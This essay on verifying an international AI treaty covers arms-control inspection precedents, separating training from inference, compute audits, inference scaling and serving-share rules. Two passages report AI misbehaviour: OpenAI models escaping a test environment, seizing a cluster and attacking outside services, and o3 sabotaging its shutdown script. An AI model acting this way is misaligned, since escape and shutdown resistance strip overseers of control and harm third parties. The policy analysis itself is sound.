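In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using data from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University.

In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other 95 percent of the time and use an international organisation's inspectors 4.9 percent of the time. In treaties with more members, the parties use an organisation's inspectors 47.4 percent of the time. Under the INF Treaty, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. The chemical weapons inspectorate, by contrast, has about 100 international staff.

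Organisations use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other do. All ten clauses that forbid interference with satellites and other national means of surveillance, and all seven that prohibit concealment, are in two-party treaties. These clauses come from agreements such as SALT I and START, so they may reflect the habits of the two superpowers more than two-party treaties in general.

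MIRI's draft fits the two-party pattern, with American and Chinese inspectors approving training runs together. For an AI treaty with many members, Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a new international organisation. The organisation would monitor computing continuously and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Some inspections would start automatically, because states have been unwilling to demand an inspection when the suspected state has a powerful ally.

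A neutral inspectorate could also ease Coe and Vaynman's problem by reporting only whether a state had complied. But both sides would have to trust it, and Iraq had good reason not to trust the UN's teams. Hiring inspectors would also be harder than in arms control. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector who left for one of those companies would bring some knowledge of its competitors.

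### Training and inference on declared chips

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, says that inspectors can verify the amount and allocation of computing now or soon, because computing is measurable and only a few companies have much of it. The amount is easier to verify. To check the allocation, inspectors need some sign that distinguishes one kind of work from another.

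One sign that distinguishes training from inference is the traffic between chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same model and repeatedly exchange updates to its weights. A much smaller group of chips can serve a model by holding a complete copy and sending out only text. Scher and Thiergart propose to use this difference by dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside.

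For a model with 100 billion weights, one set of corrections is 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A group of chips limited to sending 10 megabytes a second, which is ample for text, would need more than five hours to pass on one set, and a training run needs many thousands of sets. A group of 128 H100s working alone would take about 25 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but only three months to reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴. Enforcing that cap would require smaller groups.

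This method requires physical access to the data centre but not to anyone's code, so, like the INF sensor, it exposes few secrets. Scher and Thiergart are less hopeful that inspectors could recognise training from power consumption alone when a government is trying to hide it. They also warn that developers are getting better at training across scattered chips, which would weaken limits on traffic.

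Another approach is to check a company's own records. The company declares what each chip did, and a checker reruns a random sample of the work in a secure data centre that both sides trust. If 5 percent of the records were false, a sample of 60 would include at least one false record 95 percent of the time. Rerunning a record is much cheaper than sending a team to the site of a tremor, so governments would have less reason to haggle over the number of checks, as they did in 1963. But the same model can give slightly different answers on different runs, and checkers need a way to distinguish these differences from false records.

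The checker then has to account for the remaining chip-hours. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and the checker can confirm 97 percent of those chip-hours. The other 216,000 are enough for about 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP at the speed assumed earlier. That is just under MIRI's cap but 77 times the size at which a run needs approval, so even very good accounting can leave room for a forbidden run.

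Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on earlier research and 18 expert interviews to work out how states could combine such methods. They consider only work that uses thousands of chips for months. Like Lifland, they would have inspectors look for hidden computing as well as check declared work, and they describe six largely independent ways to do both:

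- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The last three rely on people and could start with little preparation. The first three are more precise but need substantial research before states could depend on them against a determined government. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but much of the technology does not exist yet. They also caution that a state could comply with a perfectly verified rule that did nothing to reduce the danger.

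Scher and Thiergart think inspectors can often substitute for missing technology, and MIRI's draft relies on this. Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips so they could determine whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant features in the chips would gradually take over some of this monitoring, allowing owners to use their chips more freely with fewer visits.

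Until such tools are ready, governments may have to use a cruder rule. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1920s, when the great powers could have made limits on armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but the economic cost might have been too high. Shutting data centres would also take away services that more than a billion people use.

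A less drastic choice is to permit only inference. Lui (2026), *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes between checking that chips run only permitted models and checking that training stays within agreed limits. Checking training is arguably harder, since inspectors must confirm details such as the size of each run, but it would let some training continue. A plan called AI 2040 recommends starting with the first approach, but Lui warns against putting most of the available effort into it.

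### Logs, published shares and outside audits

Companies could begin the disclosures that Dean and Larsen propose before there is a treaty. First, a company would log all its computing. For each research job, the log would record the code, datasets, type of chip and chip-hours, as well as who started the job and when. For inference, it would also record the model and the number of tokens. It would omit the text of conversations when a customer's contract forbids the company to keep it.

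The company then converts different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and uses AI systems and human reviewers to classify the work. It also estimates how much of its computing capacity was idle. In the example disclosure, 7 percent is idle, 4 percent runs programs that check for misuse, and another 4 percent goes to research that does little to improve capabilities.

Next, the company publishes the shares along with its methods, its estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where false statements carry penalties, such as financial reports. Anthropic has already disclosed a rough split this way. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of the year. Most of this went to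 research and development, and by its estimate less than a third went to serving customers. These figures measure spending, so they don't show exactly how many chip-hours each activity took.

Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen think that the basic scheme would not be robust enough if companies were under real pressure to cheat, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. They published quickly and have little confidence in any particular detail.

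An error of that size would only weaken a cap on the share of computing spent on capabilities. But at the data centre with 10,000 H100s, 6 percent of a month's computing is about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than MIRI would permit in a single run. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, expects that checking only totals, such as the ratio of training to inference, won't be enough. An auditor can start by verifying totals, but a treaty against large runs would need closer checks.

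### From the easiest distinction to the hardest

The table ranks the distinctions that an AI agreement might depend on. The order is a judgement based on the evidence above, since nobody has tested all of these distinctions against a government trying to cheat.

| What the inspector must tell apart | Main evidence | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that are on or off | A visit, power use | Easiest |
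| A very large training run and ordinary serving | Traffic between chips, continuous physical access | Moderate |
| Permitted models and other models | Rerunning a sample of the work | Moderate, once the tools exist |
| Serving customers and internal inference | Logs, customer accounts | Hard |
| Inference that feeds training and inference that does not | Logs, training datasets | Very hard |
| Capabilities research and other research | Code, results, expert judgement | Hardest |

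Inspectors need more access with each step down the table. A power meter reveals almost nothing about a company's methods, but an inspector who must decide whether an experiment improves capabilities has to understand the experiment. Making the hardest distinctions therefore exposes the most valuable secrets. Daley adds that better AI makes this worse, because the analysis that helps inspectors find violations also lets them infer more from whatever else they see.

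Governments could make some of these distinctions easier by separating the work physically, as happened when missiles moved into silos. Scher and Thiergart suggest developing chips that can only run inference. Inspectors could then count the chips available for training instead of checking what software they run. They would still need the logs to know whether the inference-only chips were answering customers or helping to design the next model.

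## The case for limiting training, limiting inference, or both

The agreements described so far suggest an argument for limiting AI training and leaving inference alone. MIRI's draft treaty mostly follows it. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Arms agreements lasted when they limited a scarce, visible and early step in making a weapon.
2. Training is the scarce, visible and early step in AI.
3. Inference only uses the capability that training created.
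4. Once a capability exists, governments find it harder to control.
5. So governments should limit training and leave inference free.

The conclusion also requires the unlisted assumption that existing models are safe enough to keep running.

### Scarce, visible and early

Nuclear safeguards fit the claim about lasting agreements. Enrichment plants are few and large, and a state has to run one long before it has a bomb. But New START restricted deployment, nearly the last stage before use, and the US and Russia stayed at or close to its limits until it expired. The protocol on blinding lasers restricts only use and transfer. The naval treaties limited production and ended within 15 years, and the US left the Iran deal after three years. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme despite a ban on development. In this small set of cases, early limits have no better record than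 late ones.

Launchers and enrichment plants are both costly, slow to replace and hard to hide. The arms control record therefore supports limiting things that are scarce and visible, but it gives little reason to prefer limits at an early stage. In AI, the scarce and visible thing is the chip, and the same chips are used for both training and inference.

A better reason to act early is that inspectors cannot confirm that every copy of a model has been deleted, though they can watch a crew take a warhead off a missile. This problem is particular to AI, and it would justify a limit on training even if no weapons treaty had ever worked that way.

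Training is also only partly scarce and visible. A large pretraining run needs thousands of chips for months, while distillation and some post-training need very few. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan relies on large computations remaining necessary. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed for a given capability 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Another such jump could come with little warning. One of their examples is a method that makes much better use of inference.

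### Longer reasoning

Ord distinguishes two ways of using more computation for inference. In *inference-at-deployment*, a model works longer on a user's request. In *inference-during-training*, a developer has a model work longer on tasks and then trains a model on the results. Both cast doubt on the idea that inference only uses what training produced, but for different reasons.

OpenAI's o1 model made deployment inference prominent in late 2024. OpenAI published a chart showing that the model's score on a hard mathematics test rose with both the amount of reinforcement learning and the computation spent on each problem. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program described earlier, had already shown that extra computation during use can greatly improve performance. With the same weights, the finished program had an Elo rating of 5,185 when it searched ahead before each move and 3,055 when it didn't. A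 400-point lead on the Elo scale means ten-to-one odds of winning, so a gap of 2,130 points implies odds of about 200,000 to one.

For language models, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

If a model pretrained at MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP used 10,000 times the normal inference, it would perform like one pretrained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) FLOP, or nearly 10²⁷. In a February 2025 essay, Ord concluded that this threatened to break governance by training thresholds. He explained that such thresholds are meant to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". A threshold that also counted inference would depend on what each user did with the model. By October 2025, Ord had softened his conclusion. Longer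 reasoning complicates training thresholds, but the models with the most training can also reason longer, and they will probably remain the most capable.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, is a common example of the problem. Caparelli Piochi points out in *The Inference Gap* that it matched the reported performance of o1 after about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, well below the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the strictest tier of the European Union's AI Act applies. The example mainly suggests that the European threshold is too high. It is weaker evidence against limiting training than it looks, because R1 would have broken MIRI's cap and it learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, which is training.

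Caparelli Piochi proposes that companies declare the most reasoning a customer can buy per request and test their models for dangerous abilities at that level. This would close a gap, since a model can pass a test on a small reasoning budget and then reason for much longer in use. But a model acting as an agent may make hundreds of requests for one task, so even a test at the maximum for a single request could understate what the model can do.

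In August 2026, MIRI published a reply to Ord by a research fellow, which does not necessarily represent MIRI's view. The reply, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), grouped models by training computation and compared their public test scores with the number of tokens each had used. To score 70 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, the best models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and the best trained with a tenth as much needed 1.6 million. The difference is a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, although the post gives it as 1.4.

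Either figure is close to Ord's rule, which implies that reducing training compute by one order of magnitude requires 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, orders of magnitude more inference compute. The two therefore roughly agree on the rate at which inference can replace training, but they differ on how far this substitution can go. Ruiloba Portilla finds that scores level off after a certain number of tokens, regardless of when the models were released, and that models with more training score higher at every token budget.

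That plateau matters more than the cost of inference. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so MIRI's cap would permit it. It uses 3.6 billion weights for each token. At the cautious speed assumed earlier, the 16 H100s that MIRI would leave unmonitored could generate about 19 billion tokens a day with it. If the exchange rate held without limit, matching a model with a hundred times as much training would take

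10^(2 × 1.4) ≈ 630 times as many tokens per answer.

A small model stops improving long before it has used 630 times as many tokens as an ordinary reply of 500. If it kept improving, anyone with half a million dollars of hardware could get around the cap for the few questions that matter most. Each reply would grow to 315,000 tokens, but the cluster could still produce 60,000 of them a day.

OpenAI's larger model, gpt-oss-120b, took nine times as much computation to train as the small one and would have exceeded the cap. On a test of scientific programming, Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model gained about five times as much from each increase in reasoning. On an easier test, the small model gained at least as much as the larger one. On hard problems, then, long reasoning seems to help most when the model has already had a lot of training.

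The data behind the reply are limited, however. Developers rarely disclose their training computation, so most figures for closed models are estimates, and the tests lean towards science and mathematics. Over time, models have generally become able to use more tokens before their performance levels off. The analysis also leaves out repeated attempts. If a model solves a problem one time in ten and a program can check the answers, 22 independent attempts have a 90 percent chance of including a correct one. A program can easily check whether some dangerous work has succeeded, such as finding a way into a computer system.

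Deployment inference therefore weakens a training cap without making it useless, at least for now. MIRI's draft would not stop better prompts from weakening the cap further, because its restrictions on research exempt methods that leave a model's weights unchanged.

### Models that improve models

Inference during training is a bigger problem for the argument, because it helps to create a capability. Ruiloba Portilla calls this concern harder to dismiss. The cost of running one standard set of tests at a given level of performance has fallen by a median of 73-fold a year, and developers increasingly build small models that are cheap to run. Both trends make it cheaper to generate training data. They do not prove that any company has a cycle of self-improvement under way, which would not be visible in public data.

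A training limit can cover some of this. MIRI's draft defines self-play and reinforcement learning as training, so they fall under its caps. European law also counts inference during training, according to Ord, but it requires oversight only once a company puts the model on the EU market. A company could go through several rounds of improvement before anyone outside knew.

Models can also contribute by doing AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reviewed the evidence after the July letter. In one experiment on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved the result by 97 percent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23 percent. The research group METR forecasts that AI will be able to do over 99 percent of AI research and development tasks by 2032, and leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by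 2028. IFP found only limited evidence that partial automation had already sped up AI progress. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, published later, shows a sharp acceleration in 2026, but we can't tell from the record alone how much of it was due to AI.

More efficient training methods weaken a training cap even when everyone obeys it, because developers can train more capable models within the same limit. If governments limited training but not inference, developers could still use AI models to look for such methods, unless governments also restricted that research. Defenders of a training limit can correctly answthat a better method does no harm until someone trains a model with it, but the cap would allow that training if it stayed within the limit.

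MIRI concedes that governments would have to control inference too once a model could cause a catastrophe just by running. Scher and colleagues say the same of a model that can do much of the work of AI development. They would limit only training because they want governments to act before such a model exists.

It may already be too late for governments to limit only training. IFP recounts that in July 2026, several instances of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to escape a restricted test environment. They took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face. This harm came from inference, though it was far short of a catastrophe. A ban on new training the next day would still have allowed those models to be run. If leading companies do automate most of their research by 2028, the case for limiting training alone will no longer hold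 under MIRI's own test.

The draft already restricts inference slightly, perhaps unintentionally. Its full definition of a cluster that needs monitoring includes a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes as well as a limit on computing power. Sixteen H200 chips would exceed the memory limit, so they would need monitoring after all. The drafters included memory to prevent secret training spread over many sites. But memory also determines which models a cluster can hold, and the four-bit version of Kimi K3.1 Pro would not fit in any cluster below the limit.

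### Control after the capability exists

Iraq's use of gas supports the idea that a capability is hard to control once it exists. With AI, the first difficulty is telling what a model is being used for. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, point out that one model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory".

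Yet governments can easily stop some inference. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as subject to export controls. The letter was vague, according to Dodge and Hochberg, but it led Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public release. A letter was enough to end public access to models that already existed because one company controlled the computers that held the weights.

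How hard it is to control inference depends on who has the weights. A government can order a company to stop serving a model, and customers will notice whether it has obeyed. It can also order the company to stop using the model internally, but it would need auditors to check. It can do almost nothing about a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Public serving is the easiest kind of inference to restrict and probably the most beneficial, while internal research that could speed up AI development is harder to detect. A rule that left all inference unrestricted would treat public serving and internal research the same way.

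### A minimum share for serving

A government could require companies to serve customers instead of capping training. In the second of the AI Futures Project's four options, a company must spend at least 70 percent of its computing on inference for outside customers and 25 percent on published safety research. That leaves 5 percent for making AI more capable. The government would measure capabilities and adjust the minimums if progress was too fast or too slow.

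This proposal treats inference for customers as the safe use of computing power, so it limits both training and internal inference. It avoids a size threshold, which developers could evade by splitting one large run into many smaller ones. Companies should also find it easier to accept than a shutdown because they would keep their revenue.

A share is not a quantity, though. Suppose a company now puts 66 percent of its computing towards capabilities, as in the example disclosure by Dean and Larsen. Under the two minimums it would have 5 percent for this, or effectively 10 percent with the side effects of safety research. That is a 6.6-fold cut. If the company's total computing doubles every year, it will be spending as much on capabilities as before after

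ln 6.6 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 2.7 years,

and better algorithms would shorten that further. The government would have to keep raising the minimums or cap the company's chips as well.

The AI Futures Project also criticizes its own option because a constant share gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. The time would be more useful later, when the risk is greater and the models can help with safety research. Ideally, the project would prefer a limit on risk. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's operations lead to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government might cap that chance at about 1 percent a month. A company could stay under the cap by training less, withdrawing a dangerous model from use or choosing a safer design, so the rule would cover both training and inference.

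Even this would permit an enormous risk. If three companies each ran the maximum risk, and the risks were independent, the total chance of disaster would reach 40 percent in about 17 months. The estimates would also be matters of judgement, so companies could lobby over them and a hostile government could abuse them. It would be much easier for an auditor to show that a company spent 60 percent on customers instead of 70.

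IFP also wants to move resources towards serving, but only if AI research becomes dangerous enough. Experts would first specify which automated research activities pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to shift computing and staff to diffusion, or to research that makes automated AI development safer or helps society withstand its effects. Diffusion means inference for customers and new applications such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

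This plan would do little harm if the dangers never appeared. IFP warns that slowing AI could delay economic growth and cures for diseases, but thinks AI research under its plan might still move much faster than today. It also worries that a frightened public would otherwise demand cruder measures, such as a ban on new data centres. The plan's weakness is that nobody has set the thresholds. If MIRI is right that nobody can predict when a dangerous ability will appear, a company may learn that it has crossed a threshold only after it has built the model.

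### Weapons uranium as reactor fuel

Moving a dangerous capacity into civilian use has a precedent. In 1991 the physicist Thomas Neff suggested that the US buy uranium from Russian warheads, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Last HEU-LEU program shipment to leave Russia* (2013). The two governments agreed in February 1993 to turn 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium into reactor fuel over 20 years. The programme became known as Megatons to Megawatts.

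The The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Caitlin Hayden* (2013) equates the 500 tonnes with 20,000 warheads. That is 25 kilograms each, about one significant quantity by the IAEA's benchmark. Russia diluted the material by mixing it with uranium of much lower enrichment. If the added uranium is natural, 1 kilogram at 90 percent needs

(0.9 − 0.04) / (0.04 − 0.00711) ≈ 26 kg

to bring the mixture down to 4 percent. By that recipe, 500 tonnes of weapons uranium would make about 13,600 tonnes of fuel. The real total was similar. NRC's *Nuclear Swords into Electric Power Plowshares* (2014), from the American nuclear regulator, reports that an American company, USEC, bought more than 14,000 tonnes from the Russian exporter Tenex. Both governments could monitor the process.

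The last shipment reached Baltimore in December 2013. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) credits the fuel with about 10 percent of American electricity since 2000. Russia was in effect selling the enrichment work it had once done for its bombs, and this work met about a third of American reactors' enrichment needs over the life of the programme, according to EIA's *Megatons to Megawatts program will conclude at the end of 2013* (2013).

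Money helped keep the agreement going. Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Shipment Completes Megatons to Megawatts Program* (2013) puts the programme's cost at $8 billion, or $400,000 for each warhead's worth of uranium. Russia earned money from material it no longer needed, and American power companies got fuel they would have had to buy anyway. Requiring an AI company to use a minimum share of its computing power to serve customers has the same attraction, because customers pay for the use of computing power that the company may not use for research.

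However, the uranium programme converted a stock of weapons material, while a serving minimum would only redirect computing capacity. Once a reactor had burned the fuel, nobody could recover the original weapons uranium, although the spent fuel contained some plutonium. An hour of computing spent on customers can't be recovered either, but the chip is just as useful for training the next day. A closer nuclear equivalent would be a rule requiring 70 percent of a country's centrifuges to make reactor fuel. Inspectors would have to stay for as long as the rule applied, because the operator could switch the centrifuges back to making weapons uranium.

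The programme also took only material that Russia could spare. Russia kept a large arsenal, and other treaties limited how much of it was deployed. Civilian demand made disarmament cheaper, but it did not limit the number of weapons. Demand for AI inference could similarly make a limit on research easier to accept, but it would not be a substitute for that limit.

### Objections to the whole approach

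Dodge and Hochberg think that treating AI as a subject for arms control is a category error. They argue that arms control counts and caps weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability like those that underlie an entire economy. In their view, competition between states depends on computing, chip factories, skilled people and electricity, and they do not think inspectors could count or cap any of these.

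The objection is strong against limits on use, as the example of the legal brief shows. The analogy also obscures a drawback of limits, since a cap on training would hold back far more legitimate work than the cap on sarin does. People who cite the chemical cap as a precedent for AI therefore can't assume that countries would be as willing to sign.

This argument is less convincing against limits on inputs. Nuclear safeguards also deal with an industry that has large civilian uses. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want the US to deny China advanced chips, the machines that make them and cloud access to them. To do this, the US government must know where the chips are and who is using them, which is much of what a treaty would require. The leaks they describe affect both export controls and a treaty. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that contained restricted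 Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through the cloud. Under a treaty, inspectors could at least visit the declared sites.

Their case against a deal with China does not depend on what kind of technology AI is. They expect American courts to enforce a treaty at home while the Chinese leadership makes sure Chinese companies ignore it. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations during the Cold War, and they argue that the side that complies also learns less about the weapon. The Soviet biological programme and the nuclear test moratorium both support their case. An agreement that China could break without being detected would be worse for the US than no agreement.

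This is a reason to refuse an unverifiable treaty, but it rules out every treaty only if verification is impossible. Dodge and Hochberg believe it is, because AI companies keep their technology secret. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, though the tools for verification are not ready. The sceptics' objection is therefore stronger against a treaty signed now than against one that governments spend several years preparing.

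Their alternative is for the US to restrict China's access and go as fast as possible itself. This too would work only for a limited time, since they cite estimates that the West will keep its hold on key technologies for another five to ten years. It also does nothing to prevent accidents with American models, because keeping chips from China does not make those models safer. Dodge and Hochberg describe an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers had told it to allow the shutdown.

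China has its own reason to distrust a deal. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the US must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to get one. Dodge and Hochberg, by contrast, think China wants an agreement because it is behind. Both views could be right, since a training freeze that both sides obeyed would preserve the American lead, while one that only the US obeyed would let China overtake it. Better verification would therefore make a deal more acceptable to Washington and less attractive to a Chinese government that hoped to cheat.

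Leaving inference unrestricted would also make a limit on training harder for China to accept. After a halt to training, the country with more chips, currently the US, could run more copies of its models and let each one reason for longer. China might therefore ask for a limit on inference, or on the number of chips, in return for accepting a limit on training.
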